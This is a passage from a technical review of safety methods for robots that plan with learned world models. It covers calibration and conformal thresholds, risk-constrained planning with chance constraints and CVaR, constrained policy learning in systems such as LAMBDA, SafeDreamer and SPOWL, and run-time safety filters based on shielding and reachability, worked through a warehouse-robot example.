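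| Cart and pole, 30 frames | Direct | 34% | 0.739 | 0.006 |
| Cart and pole, 30 frames | World model | 28% | 0.259 | 0.011 |
| Donkey car, 90 frames | Direct | 43% | 0.280 | 0.075 |
| Donkey car, 90 frames | World model | 42% | 0.221 | 0.146 |

Recalibration improved 142 of 144 results across eight predictors, nine combinations of system and horizon, and two measures, the ECE and the Brier score. It helped least on the physical car, where the world model's predictions were still off by almost 15 percentage points on average. A low ECE didn't always mean a useful forecast. One world model for the racing car had an ECE of 0.0007 but a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50 percent.

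The evidence that forecasting with a world model helps is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. On the racing car, the best world model beat every direct predictor at all three horizons, but other world models did worse than the direct predictors. On the donkey car, the best world model and the best direct predictor tied at the two longer horizons on the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms.

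Mao and colleagues also put a margin of error around each probability. They sorted held-out cases by predicted safety into groups of equal size, drew many random samples from each group, and recorded the gap between each sample's average prediction and the observed rate. They used a conformal quantile of these gaps as the group's margin. In tests, the margins contained the true error 96 to 99 percent of the time, against a target of 95 percent.

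However, the margins apply to the average of a group, not to individual cases, and they are wide. For the racing car, they averaged 9 percentage points. With that margin, a predicted risk of 0.5 percent could mean anything from zero to nearly 10 percent, so a planner with a 1 percent limit couldn't use the prediction.

The evaluator also has to stay calibrated despite the world model's errors, since forecast images are blurrier than real ones. On forecasts that looked very different from the training images, the racing car's evaluator classed 53 percent of unsafe cases as safe. The remedy is to make several altered copies of each image, for example by rotating or recolouring it, and adjust the evaluator slightly so that its average prediction over the copies becomes more confident. This cut the share to 7 percent. Training a model to be more confident could easily damage its calibration,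 but the comparison reports only accuracy.

Mao and colleagues note that their approach requires visible danger and many labelled failures. They labelled over 10,000 donkey-car images in 5 to 10 hours, which was practical because a car can leave its lane on a test track without hurting anyone.

### Calibrating each kind of situation separately

A threshold can be right on average but wrong in the situations that matter most. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) studied this problem with a simulated robot that crossed normal and slippery ground. The robot's dynamics model covered only normal ground. On slippery ground, each movement carried the robot 1.3 times as far. For each action, the system predicted a region that should contain the robot's next state 90 percent of the time.

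The OCULAR method compresses a camera view of the ground ahead into six numbers and combines these with the robot's velocity and action. A decision tree sorts past transitions into groups with similar prediction errors, and each group gets its own conformal threshold. The calibration data came from maps other than the one under test. An earlier method, LUCCa, also used local groups but needed data from the test map because it grouped transitions by the robot's position.

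| Method | Coverage on normal ground | Coverage on slippery ground | Runs completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 90% | 6% | 0–33% |
| One threshold for all situations | 100% | 62–72% | 0% |
| LUCCa | 91% | 93–94% | 100% |
| OCULAR | 91% | 91–94% | 100% |

The ranges cover four maps, with 30 runs on each. On normal ground, the single threshold produced regions 40 to 53 times larger than necessary, so every plan appeared to end in a collision and the planner could not rank good plans above bad ones. On slippery ground, the regions were too small. Without data from the test map, OCULAR did about as well as LUCCa. In a more realistic simulation of icy roads, OCULAR's coverage stayed between 90 and 92 percent.

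The guarantee covers only one step. For longer plans, OCULAR chains its corrected predictions, but Marques and Berenson make no theoretical claim about the result. They also assume the robot identifies obstacles perfectly. In addition, they found that some settings of the method produced groups with too little coverage.

Local thresholds need much more data when the limit is strict. A 20-step warehouse plan requires a limit of 0.05 percent per step, which takes at least 1,999 calibration transitions in every group. A robot can log that many ordinary transitions within an hour, but applying the same approach to harmful trajectories would take 19 harmful trajectories in every group for a miss rate of 5 percent.

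Research on calibrating learned dynamics models goes back at least to *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Guarantees for each kind of situation, based only on what the robot sees, are more recent.

### How calibration breaks in use

A reliability table measures calibration on the mix of cases in the held-out log, and a planner changes that mix. The planner may find routes that no logged trip took, and it tends to pick routes whose risk the model underestimates, because it chooses the lowest predicted risk. The environment also changes as brakes wear out and new packers arrive who don't yet know how the robots move.

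The steps of one trajectory are also not exchangeable with those of another. Nineteen frames from a single collision are nearly identical, so engineers can't use them in place of frames from 19 different collisions when setting a threshold. Luo and colleagues suggest taking each calibration example from a different scene. Several moments from one new scene can then each have the guaranteed miss rate, although misses may still occur together.

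Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with drift by adjusting the threshold after every outcome. Suppose the warehouse model predicts a region of the floor where a packer will be one second later, and the region should miss the packer 5 percent of the time. If $\alpha$ is this target and $\alpha_t$ is the error rate that the system uses to build the region at step $t$, the update is

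$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the packer was outside the region and 0 otherwise. With a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.00475 and makes the next region larger. Each success raises it by 0.00025, so 19 successes cancel one miss. A larger step size responds faster to change but makes the regions fluctuate more.

The guarantee requires no assumption about how the data arise. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the region covers the whole floor, so no miss can occur and $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it exceeds 1, the region is empty and every outcome is a miss. Since $\alpha_t$ can't drift away, adding up all the updates gives

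$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

If $\alpha_1$ starts at the 5 percent target, the right-hand side is 191 divided by $T$. The observed miss rate is then certain to be within 1 percentage point of the target after 19,100 forecasts, which takes a little over five hours at one per second. If the warehouse instead adapted its threshold for missed collisions, $T$ would count only collisions. The same certainty would then require 19,100 collisions, or more than 9 million trips at 20 collisions per 10,000 trips.

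Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock volatility with a target coverage of 90 percent. They report that it performed well on all 12 stocks they examined, whereas a fixed threshold gave coverage far from the target on several, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. However, they measured coverage over two-year windows, which are too long for judging a robot's collision risk.

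The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the misses may all come in the hour after a change, when people are in most danger. A system could meet the target by predicting the whole floor 95 percent of the time and nothing the other 5 percent. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds for shorter periods without needing to know the size of the change in advance, but these bounds loosen when conditions change quickly.

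### Outcomes that nobody sees

Adaptive methods also need to observe the outcomes. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) explains that the updates depend only on the sequence of hits and misses. A blocked action adds nothing to that sequence, because nobody learns whether it would have caused harm. Luo and colleagues define a dangerous situation as one that becomes unsafe without corrective action, so a successful intervention prevents the outcome that would confirm the danger.

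In the example with 10,000 plans, the log would contain 10 collisions among 7,850 accepted plans. Nothing in the log would identify the other 190 harmful plans among the 2,150 blocked ones, so the warehouse could not calculate its miss rate of 5 percent. If it labelled all the blocked plans "no collision" and retrained the model, the model would learn to predict that the most dangerous plans are safe.

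Leaving the blocked plans out of the training data avoids these false labels, but the reliability table then has no cases above the threshold, so the data cannot show that an aisle the filter always blocks is harmless. Resetting the conformal threshold would lower it, because all 10 recorded collisions scored below the old one. Each further reset would lower it again and block more safe plans.

To estimate how blocked plans would have turned out, engineers can keep calibration data from before the filter was active, replay the plans in a simulator, or carry out a random sample of them where nobody can get hurt. For example, a warehouse could run 1 in 50 of its blocked plans in a closed hall, with dummies in place of packers, and count each result 50 times when it estimates the miss rate. The estimate would be accurate only if the dummies moved the way packers do.

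## Choosing plans under a limit on risk

Once the planner has a probability of harm for each plan, it still has to weigh that risk against the reward. Suppose the warehouse robot can take three routes to the loading dock, and the reward measures time saved.

| Route | Reward | Probability of harm | Score with weight 100 | With weight 200 | With weight 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2% | 8 | 6 | −10 |
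| Second | 8 | 0.5% | 7.5 | 7 | 3 |
| Third | 5 | 0.1% | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4 |

### Penalties and limits

The scores in the table come from a penalty on risk. The planner picks the plan with the highest value of

$$R-\lambda P,$$

where $R$ is the reward, $P$ is the probability of harm, and the weight $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that the warehouse would give up to prevent one collision. The choice switches from the first route to the second at a weight of about 133, where the penalty on the extra 1.5 percentage points of risk equals the 2 extra units of reward. It switches to the third route at 750. The driving system RaWMPC ranks its plans by a penalty of this kind.

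A penalty sets no ceiling on risk. If an urgent order raised the reward of the first route to 20, a planner with a weight of 200 would take that route again, although it would be as dangerous as before. A chance constraint, which requires the probability of the harmful event to stay below a stated limit $\delta$, prevents this:

$$\max R\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\le\delta.$$

With a 1 percent limit on risk, the planner chooses the second route, and with a 0.2 percent limit it chooses the third, however large the reward of the first. But the planner ignores differences in risk below the limit. It would choose a route with a reward of 8.1 and a risk of 0.9 percent over the second route, even though the reward is only 0.1 higher.

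The third criterion limits expected cost. A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with a safety cost $c_t$ and a limit $d$ on its expected total. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d.$$

If every collision costs 100, the three routes have expected costs of 2, 0.5 and 0.1, and a planner with a limit of 1 chooses the second route. If the robot drives faster on the second route, so that a collision there costs 1,000, that route's expected cost rises to 5 and the planner chooses the third.

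Because this limit applies to an average, the agent can earn more reward on average by choosing between plans at random. Under a 1 percent limit, the robot could take the first route on one trip in three and the second on the others. Its average risk would be 1 percent and its average reward 8.67 instead of 8. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies* (2020) notes that randomised policies are strictly more powerful under a risk limit, and finds them by combining tree search with linear programming. However, the extra reward comes from trips that carry twice the permitted risk. If the limit is meant to protect the people present on each trip, the warehouse should apply it to every trip separately.

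### Rare harms with large losses

A chance constraint ignores how bad a harm is, and an expected-cost limit can't distinguish a frequent small loss from a rare large one. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in a stated worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, can. For a loss $L$, it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_c\Big\{c+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,L-c)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best value of $c$ is the loss at which the worst fraction begins. Two plans with the same average loss show how much depends on $\alpha$:

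| Measure | Loss of 100 with probability 2% | Loss of 1,000 with probability 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2 | 2 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 40 | 40 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 100 | 200 |
| Meets a 1% chance constraint | No | Yes |

The worst 5 percent of outcomes include every harmful outcome of either plan, so each plan's average loss over that 5 percent is its mean loss divided by 0.05. In the worst 1 percent, the first plan always loses 100, while the second loses either 1,000 or nothing. A planner that minimises CVaR at 1 percent therefore picks the first plan, but the chance constraint allows only the second. If the larger loss is a death and the smaller one a bruise, CVaR seems the better criterion, provided the losses reflect that difference.

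CVaR is hard to estimate because it depends on so few outcomes. In 1,000 rollouts of the second plan, the worst 1 percent are only ten rollouts. There is a 14 percent chance that no rollout contains the loss of 1,000, in which case the estimated CVaR would be zero.

The world model also has to predict more than averages. A value-equivalent model, which learns only what it needs to predict expected reward, could represent both plans as a guaranteed loss of 2. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that such a model is not sufficient for optimal risk-sensitive planning. It proposes models that also preserve selected statistics of the return distribution. In three small environments, planning with these models gave better results than with value-equivalent ones. In the tests on CVaR, value-equivalent models did worse as CVaR averaged over a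 smaller fraction of the worst outcomes.

*RiskZero* (ICML 2026) applies this idea to MuZero, the game-playing agent that plans with a value-equivalent model. RiskZero learns distributions instead of expected values, uses them to estimate the risk of whole trajectories, and directs its tree search away from rare but severe outcomes. The paper reports that RiskZero consistently outperformed the best existing risk-sensitive methods and needed less experience, both on image-based environments designed for risk-sensitive learning and on larger combinatorial tasks. It also proves that RiskZero converges to an optimal risk-sensitive policy. The comparisons support planning with distributions, but they don't count safety violations, and the convergence proof doesn't show how large the errors are after limited training.

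### Model-predictive control with a risk limit

With three routes, the planner can compare every option. With 20 free choices of movement, it has to search. The planning version of SafeDreamer, the Dreamer-based agent of Huang and colleagues, searches in rounds as PlaNet does, but adds a safety check. Each round of this search, called the constrained cross-entropy method, has five steps:

1. The planner draws a batch of action sequences and adds some from a learned policy that pursues reward.
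2. The world model predicts the reward and the safety cost of each sequence.
3. The planner scales the predicted cost up to a whole episode and marks the sequence as safe if the result is below the limit.
4. If there are enough safe sequences, it ranks them by reward. Otherwise it ranks all sequences by cost, lowest first.
5. It fits normal distributions to the best-ranked sequences and draws the next batch from them.

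After the last round, the planner draws one more sequence from the final distributions and executes its first action.

For a chance constraint, the planner would run many rollouts of each sequence in step 2, then check in step 3 whether the share with a collision exceeds the limit. A second version of SafeDreamer combines a limit with a penalty. It ranks the safe sequences by reward minus weighted cost, so it still favors lower risk among plans that meet the limit.

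The sequence drawn after the last round is new, so the planner has not checked it against the limit. If half of the best sequences pass a packer on the left and half on the right, their average runs into the packer. Later rounds usually settle on one side, but a planner can avoid the problem by executing the best sequence it has tested.

Step 4 applies when no candidate qualifies. If the least risky of the warehouse robot's candidates has a 3 percent chance of a collision, SafeDreamer's rule would select that plan even though it breaks the 1 percent limit. This is sensible for a robot that is already in danger, because it has to do something. A robot that has not yet entered the aisle should wait instead, so the candidates should always include stopping and, where possible, backing away. The planner should also record each time it breaks the limit, because a robot that often finds no acceptable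 plan may have a poor model or an unrealistic limit.

A fixed limit can also prevent learning. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) tested several fixed limits on predicted long-term cost. Early in training, the agent behaved unsafely and its cost estimates were high, so low limits allowed almost no exploration. Its reward rose only once the estimates fell below the limit. Higher limits avoided this but sharply increased violations.

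Replanning also means that a limit on each plan does not limit the risk of the whole trip. If each plan may carry a 1 percent risk, all of it on the first step, a robot that replans after every step accepts another 1 percent each time. Over 20 steps, the risk reaches about 18 percent. Latyshev and colleagues calculate that a planner that allows one violation per three-step plan could accumulate about 70 violations in a 200-step episode. The warehouse could instead give each trip a risk budget of 1 percent and subtract the predicted risk of each step taken. By the union bound, the trip then stays within the limit if the predictions are correct.

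### Learning a policy under a limit

Running hundreds of rollouts before every action may take too long. The alternative is to train a policy in imagination to respect the limit. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, did this with LAMBDA. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected cost, the constrained problem is equivalent to

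$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;J(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is a penalty weight that training adjusts automatically. After each update of the policy, it changes by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\;\lambda+\mu\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big\},$$

where $\mu$ is a step size. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it is below.

In the three-route example, suppose the limit is 1 percent, the step size is 10,000, and the policy always takes the route with the highest score. With a weight of 0, the policy takes the first route, which is 1 percentage point over the limit, so the weight rises by 100. At 100 it still takes the first route, and the weight rises to 200. It then takes the second route, which is 0.5 percentage points under the limit, so the weight falls to 150 and then to 100. At 100 the policy returns to the first route.

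From then on, the policy takes the first route after one in every three updates. Its average risk is exactly 1 percent, as with the randomised choice, but no policy in the cycle has that risk. If engineers stop training at the wrong moment, they deploy a robot with a 2 percent risk. LAMBDA adds a term for the square of the excess, which makes the updates smoother. SafeDreamer's combined planner uses a controller that also responds to how fast the excess changes. Engineers should still measure the risk of the policy they deploy.

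LAMBDA has a recurrent state-space model like Dreamer's and draws five versions of its parameters from an approximate posterior. It produces rollouts with each version, then uses the highest estimate of reward and the highest estimate of cost. Optimism about reward encourages the agent to explore, and pessimism about cost discourages it from relying on a single favourable model. LAMBDA found safer and more rewarding policies this way than when it averaged the five models.

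As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six tasks from Safety-Gym, a simulator in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles. LAMBDA saw only camera images and trained for one or two million steps. The three baselines learned without a world model and trained for 10 million steps, or 100 million on the hardest task. LAMBDA was the only method to meet the safety limit on all six tasks. On three of them, it earned as much reward as a version without the limit. On the box-pushing task, it met the limit but never learned to push the box to the goal.

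The limit was also loose, at an average cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. If each step in contact with an obstacle adds 1 to the cost, an agent could touch an obstacle in every episode and still comply. LAMBDA also broke the limit during training. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) presents CERL, a method meant to prevent this. CERL replaces the multiplier with a penalty that grows without bound as the worst model's predicted cost approaches the limit. On three tasks with the same limit, CERL stayed within it throughout training, whereas LAMBDA took about 1.5 million steps to get within it. Guaranteeing that an agent stays within the limit would require assumptions that are hard to verify, including that the first policy is already safe.

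SafeDreamer followed in 2023 with a much stricter limit. The version that trains a policy in imagination incurred far less cost than LAMBDA. The versions that plan before each action earned more reward than the trained policy on a task with moving obstacles, which Huang and colleagues attribute to predicting changes in real time. The trained policy did better at pushing a box because it learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box, a trick the planners had difficulty finding.

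One of their baselines planned with the true simulator instead of a learned model, and it still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. It planned over a short horizon and did not estimate the harm that would follow. Even with a perfect model, an agent can therefore reach a position where it can no longer avoid harm.

### How planners exploit errors

Suppose the planner compares 1,000 plans, each with a true risk of 5 percent, and tests each with 100 rollouts. The probability that a plan shows no harm is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6 percent, so about six plans will appear perfectly safe. About 31 more will show harm in only one rollout, so they also meet a 1 percent limit. The planner prefers the six, although they are as dangerous as the others. Each estimate is unbiased before the choice, but the lowest of the 1,000 is far below the true risk.

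Errors in the model have the same effect, and more rollouts don't remove them. Suppose the model multiplies the true risk of each plan by a random factor whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of its predictions are within a factor of 2.7 of the truth. If every plan has a true risk of 5 percent, the lowest prediction depends on how many plans the planner compares:

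| Plans compared | Typical lowest prediction | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 5% |

A better search therefore makes the forecast for the chosen plan less reliable. With ten candidates, the planner would usually find no plan with a forecast risk under 1 percent and stop, but with 1,000 it would find one and go ahead. Policies trained in imagination have the same problem, since training also searches for behaviour that scores well in the model.

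This makes some favourable results hard to interpret. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) describes an agent that searches for safe skills, which are short patterns of behaviour, by repeatedly sampling some and keeping those with the lowest predicted risk. In four environments, the average predicted risk fell over six rounds, and the paper concludes that the search finds safer skills. But the paper measured the result with the same predictor that guided the search, so the predicted risk would have fallen even if the search had found only skills whose risk the predictor underestimated. To tell the difference, the researchers would have to execute the skills from the first and last rounds and compare the harm they caused.

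### Checking the chosen plan and assuming the worst

Fresh rollouts make sampling errors easy to correct. The planner uses its first 100 rollouts per plan only to choose a plan, then tests that plan with 300 new ones. If none of the new rollouts shows harm, the rule of three puts the risk in the model below 1 percent. A plan with a true risk of 5 percent would pass this test about once in five million attempts. Testing another plan after each failure gives bad plans more chances to pass, so the planner should limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter.

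The planner could instead use an upper confidence bound for every candidate during the search. A plan that causes no harm in 100 rollouts would then have an estimated risk of 3 percent instead of zero. For the bounds to hold for all 1,000 plans at once with 95 percent confidence, each plan would need about 990 rollouts without harm. That is almost a million rollouts in total, compared with 100,300 for the search followed by one fresh test.

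The planner can check for errors in the model itself by using a second model that was trained on different data and not used in the search. It can also guard against these errors with pessimistic estimates. LAMBDA uses the highest cost estimate from its five models, and other planners add a penalty for uncertainty.

Too much pessimism can also lead to worse solutions. Latyshev and colleagues compared three ways of combining an ensemble's estimates when training a value function for cost, and found that averaging them worked best. Taking the lowest estimate led to dangerous violations, while taking the highest led to overestimates and worse solutions, probably because each update builds on the last and the excess accumulates.

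### A short horizon and a policy to fall back on

A shorter horizon gives the model's errors less time to grow and the planner fewer combinations of actions in which to find them. SPOWL, Latyshev and colleagues' agent, plans only three steps ahead and uses value functions to estimate the later reward and cost. When they removed the estimate of later cost from a planner with a fixed limit, the planner could detect danger too late. It stayed safe only with an extremely small limit, which greatly reduced its reward.

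SPOWL compares plans with its trained safe policy instead of setting a fixed limit on planned cost. It simulates what the policy would do and calculates the average reward and cost of those rollouts. A new plan qualifies only if it is at least as good on both measures. If none qualifies, the planner continues its search from the policy's sequences. Before acting, the agent compares the plan's first action with the policy's action and executes the planned one only if the value functions rate it no worse for reward or cost. More than 60 percent of the agent's actions came from plans.

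The following table gives the average reward and cost per episode on seven simulated tasks after five million training steps. TD-MPC2, the model SPOWL is based on, does not account for safety.

| Task | SPOWL: reward, cost | SafeDreamer: reward, cost | TD-MPC2: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 26.9, 1.5 | 12.0, 10.3 | 27.5, 52.3 |
| Point robot, goal with more hazards | 13.7, 4.8 | 5.2, 0 | 27.4, 179.0 |
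| Point robot, pushing a box | 18.7, 1.8 | 12.5, 7.3 | 20.8, 34.2 |
| Point robot, pressing buttons | 10.0, 5.4 | 0.1, 0.3 | 33.4, 103.3 |
| Car, goal | 31.3, 1.0 | 6.6, 0 | 34.8, 51.2 |
| Dog-like robot, goal | 19.0, 0.3 | 1.1, 0 | 27.9, 72.6 |
| Ant-like robot, goal | 38.9, 2.0 | 0.2, 0 | 61.0, 70.9 |

SPOWL's reward was only 2 percent below TD-MPC2's on the first task but 70 percent below it on the button task. The best of the four baselines without a world model matched SPOWL's reward on the button task, but at ten times SPOWL's cost. SafeDreamer had a lower cost than SPOWL on five tasks, but it earned almost no reward on three of those, and an agent that stands still also has zero cost. The comparison does not suit SafeDreamer well, because all agents received position and distance measurements, whereas SafeDreamer's main results used images. It also could not begin collecting data on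 the ant task because some episodes were too short for it.

SPOWL also learned from its own violations. On the first task, its average cost during training was 0.0133 per step, or about 66,000 over five million steps. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge early violations as a limitation. The value functions that check a plan learn from the same data as the model that produced it, so they may repeat the model's errors.

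### Tightening the constraint to allow for model error

The planner can also treat obstacles as larger than they are. Suppose a robot must stay 50 centimetres from people, and in tests it rarely strayed more than 20 centimetres from its predicted path. If every plan keeps a distance of 70 centimetres, the robot will respect the 50-centimetre limit as long as it strays no more than 20 centimetres. However, the extra margin makes some gaps too narrow to use.

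Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, set this margin by conformal prediction. For each calibration problem, they record the largest distance between the predicted and true paths across all plans that the model predicts will succeed. Because the margin covers the worst of these plans, it allows for the planner choosing one on which the model is especially wrong. Executing every such plan is impossible in practice, so they used ten per problem, and a stronger planner might find a plan with a larger error than any of those ten.

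The method was tested on 100 new problems with random obstacles. One test system was a simulated quadcopter with a learned model and random disturbances. As the required probability of success rose from 30 to 90 percent, the share of executed plans that reached the goal without a collision rose from about 80 to 100 percent, compared with about 55 percent without a margin. But the planner found plans for fewer problems as the requirement rose.

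The guarantee is an average over problems, so a particular warehouse may have a higher failure rate. The average also includes problems for which the planner finds no plan, and these do not count as failures. If the planner finds plans for only half of the problems, a 10 percent failure rate over all of them could mean that 20 percent of the executed plans fail. This did not happen in the experiments, where the executed plans always succeeded at least as often as required.

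Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, apply tightening to a world model that learns from images. Their controller, SLS², uses held-out data to bound the model's error at each step. It then calculates how these errors could accumulate while the controller corrects for them, which gives a tube of possible latent states around the plan. A classifier $c$ gives each latent state a safety score, with positive scores for safe states. The planned state $\zeta_k$ at step $k$ has to satisfy

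$$c(\zeta_k)\ge\eta+\tau_k,$$

where $\eta$ is a conformal margin for the classifier's errors and $\tau_k$ is a margin for the width of the tube. The whole tube also has to stay in a region of latent states that resembles the calibration data.

The tests used three simulated tasks with about 35 different starts and goals each. A two-jointed arm had to avoid certain joint angles, a robot arm had to move a cube without rising above 9 centimetres, and two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The table gives the share of trials that respected the constraint, then the share that reached the goal.

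| Controller | Two-jointed arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100%, 100% | 94%, 97% | 100%, 89% |
| Same planner without the tube | 100%, 97% | 31%, 86% | 69%, 92% |
| Latent safety filter | 100%, 100% | 0%, 89% | 37%, 100% |
| No safety constraint | 0%, 100% | 0%, 83% | 54%, 100% |

The second row shows the benefit of the tube most clearly, because the planner, the model and the constraint are the same. Requiring plans to stay near familiar latent states made little difference on its own. With neither that requirement nor the tube, the planner satisfied the constraint in 25 percent of the cube trials and 78 percent of the rope trials. The tube added little computing time, though a step still took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds.

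Nath and colleagues prove that the tube contains the true latent states with a chosen probability. The proof assumes that errors during control are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. A planner that seeks out unusual actions can violate this assumption, so they calibrate on varied, randomised movements to make it more plausible. The proof covers only latent states, so physical safety also depends on the classifier and on whether the encoder has kept the relevant information.

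By the rule of three, 35 trials without a violation show only that the true violation rate is below about 9 percent. Nath and colleagues also moved a rope with two real robot arms, but those trials used the planner without safety constraints.

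## Blocking unsafe actions in robots at run time

A safety filter is separate from the task policy, the controller that proposes the robot's actions. The filter either passes each proposed action or replaces it with one from a fallback policy designed only to avoid harm. The task policy can be a planner, a network that imitates demonstrations or a person with a joystick, so a warehouse could install new delivery software and keep the same filter. But because the filter ignores the task, its interventions can leave deliveries unfinished.

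### Shielding in a known model

If engineers can write down every state and every transition probability, they can calculate the risk of each action exactly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), which Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues presented as an invited conference paper in 2020, uses probabilistic model checking, a family of algorithms for such calculations. Let $m_k(s)$ be the lowest probability of harm within $k$ steps that any behaviour can achieve from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is harmful, and $m_0$ is 0 for all other states. From a state that is not yet harmful, action $a$ has the risk

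$$\rho_k(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,m_{k-1}(s'),\qquad m_k(s)=\min_a\rho_k(s,a).$$

A probabilistic shield blocks actions whose risk is too high. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a packer will step into the aisle. If that happens, a robot that brakes as hard as it can will still hit the packer 20 percent of the time if it was driving fast and 1 percent if it was driving slowly. Driving fast therefore has a 2 percent risk of a collision, driving slowly 0.1 percent and waiting zero. With a 1 percent limit, the shield blocks only driving fast.

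If every action exceeds the limit, the shield has to allow the least risky one. It could instead block any action with more than, say, ten times the lowest available risk, so that at least one action always remains. But in the example the lowest risk is zero, so this rule would also block driving slowly. As with replanning, a limit on each action does not limit the risk of a whole trip.

Many shields treat an action in a given state as either safe or unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) instead combines the task policy with noisy sensor readings to produce a safer policy. This policy can make an action that may be unsafe less likely without forbidding it.

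### The safety value of a state

A robot that sees the warehouse through a camera has no list of states to sum over. Filters for such robots often use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. It starts from a margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive in safe states and negative in harmful ones. A run is only as safe as its worst moment, so its score is the smallest margin along the way. The best score that the robot can achieve from state $s_0$ is

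$$V(s_0)=\max_{a_0,a_1,\dots}\;\min\{\ell(s_0),\ell(s_1),\ell(s_2),\dots\}.$$

No action can change the present margin $\ell(s_0)$. The rest of the run is the same problem again, starting from the next state. If $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, this gives

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\;\max_a V(f(s,a))\Big\}.$$

The safety value is the smaller of the current safety margin and the best safety value the robot can reach at the next step. If it is negative, every possible sequence of actions ends in harm, even if no harm has occurred yet.

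Suppose the robot is driving at 3 metres per second towards a stationary packer, and coming within half a metre counts as harm. The margin is the distance in metres minus 0.5. Each second the robot either drives on or brakes. Braking reduces its speed by 1 metre per second, so it covers 2 metres, then 1 metre, and then stands still. The table shows the values at full speed, which the recursion fills in from the bottom row up.

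| Distance | Present margin | Next value if it brakes | Next value if it drives on | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m | 8.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 m | 5.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 m | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 m | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

At 3 metres from the packer, the robot needs the whole distance to stop. A filter with a threshold of zero lets it drive on at 9 metres, because the next value is 2.5, but makes it brake at 6 metres. Checking only the present margin would raise no alarm until the robot had hit the packer.

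### Choosing a threshold for a margin

The value of 2.5 at 6 metres means that the robot can stay 2.5 metres outside the half-metre limit if it acts as well as possible from then on. It does not measure how often the robot will hit someone. Its scale is also arbitrary. With a threshold of 3, the robot brakes at 9 metres because driving on leads to a value of 2.5. If engineers doubled every margin in the table, that value would be 5 and the robot would drive on, even though the same states would still be unsafe.

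Engineers therefore can't derive the threshold from a 1 percent limit on risk. In theory the threshold should be zero, but a positive one leaves room for errors. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot needs 6 metres to stop instead of 3. With a threshold of zero, it brakes at 6 metres and hits the packer. With a threshold of 3, it brakes at 9 metres and stops 3 metres away. On a dry floor, the threshold of 3 makes the robot stop 6 metres away, which delays it needlessly. To measure how much risk a threshold allows, engineers have to count how often harm followed at different values in held-out runs, and repeat the count whenever they retrain the filter.

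### Latent safety filters

A distance is a natural margin for collisions, but it is hard to write one down for spilling the contents of a bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learned the margin from labelled images and solved the recursion in the latent space of a world model. Their failure classifier $\ell$ minimises

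$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}}\max(0,\delta-\ell(z))+\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{fail}}\max(0,\delta+\ell(z)),$$

which pushes safe latent states above $\delta$ and failures below $-\delta$. Because the loss averages the two groups separately, rare failures have as much influence as common safe states.

Reinforcement learning then trains a value network and a fallback policy on

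$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a\mathbb E\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

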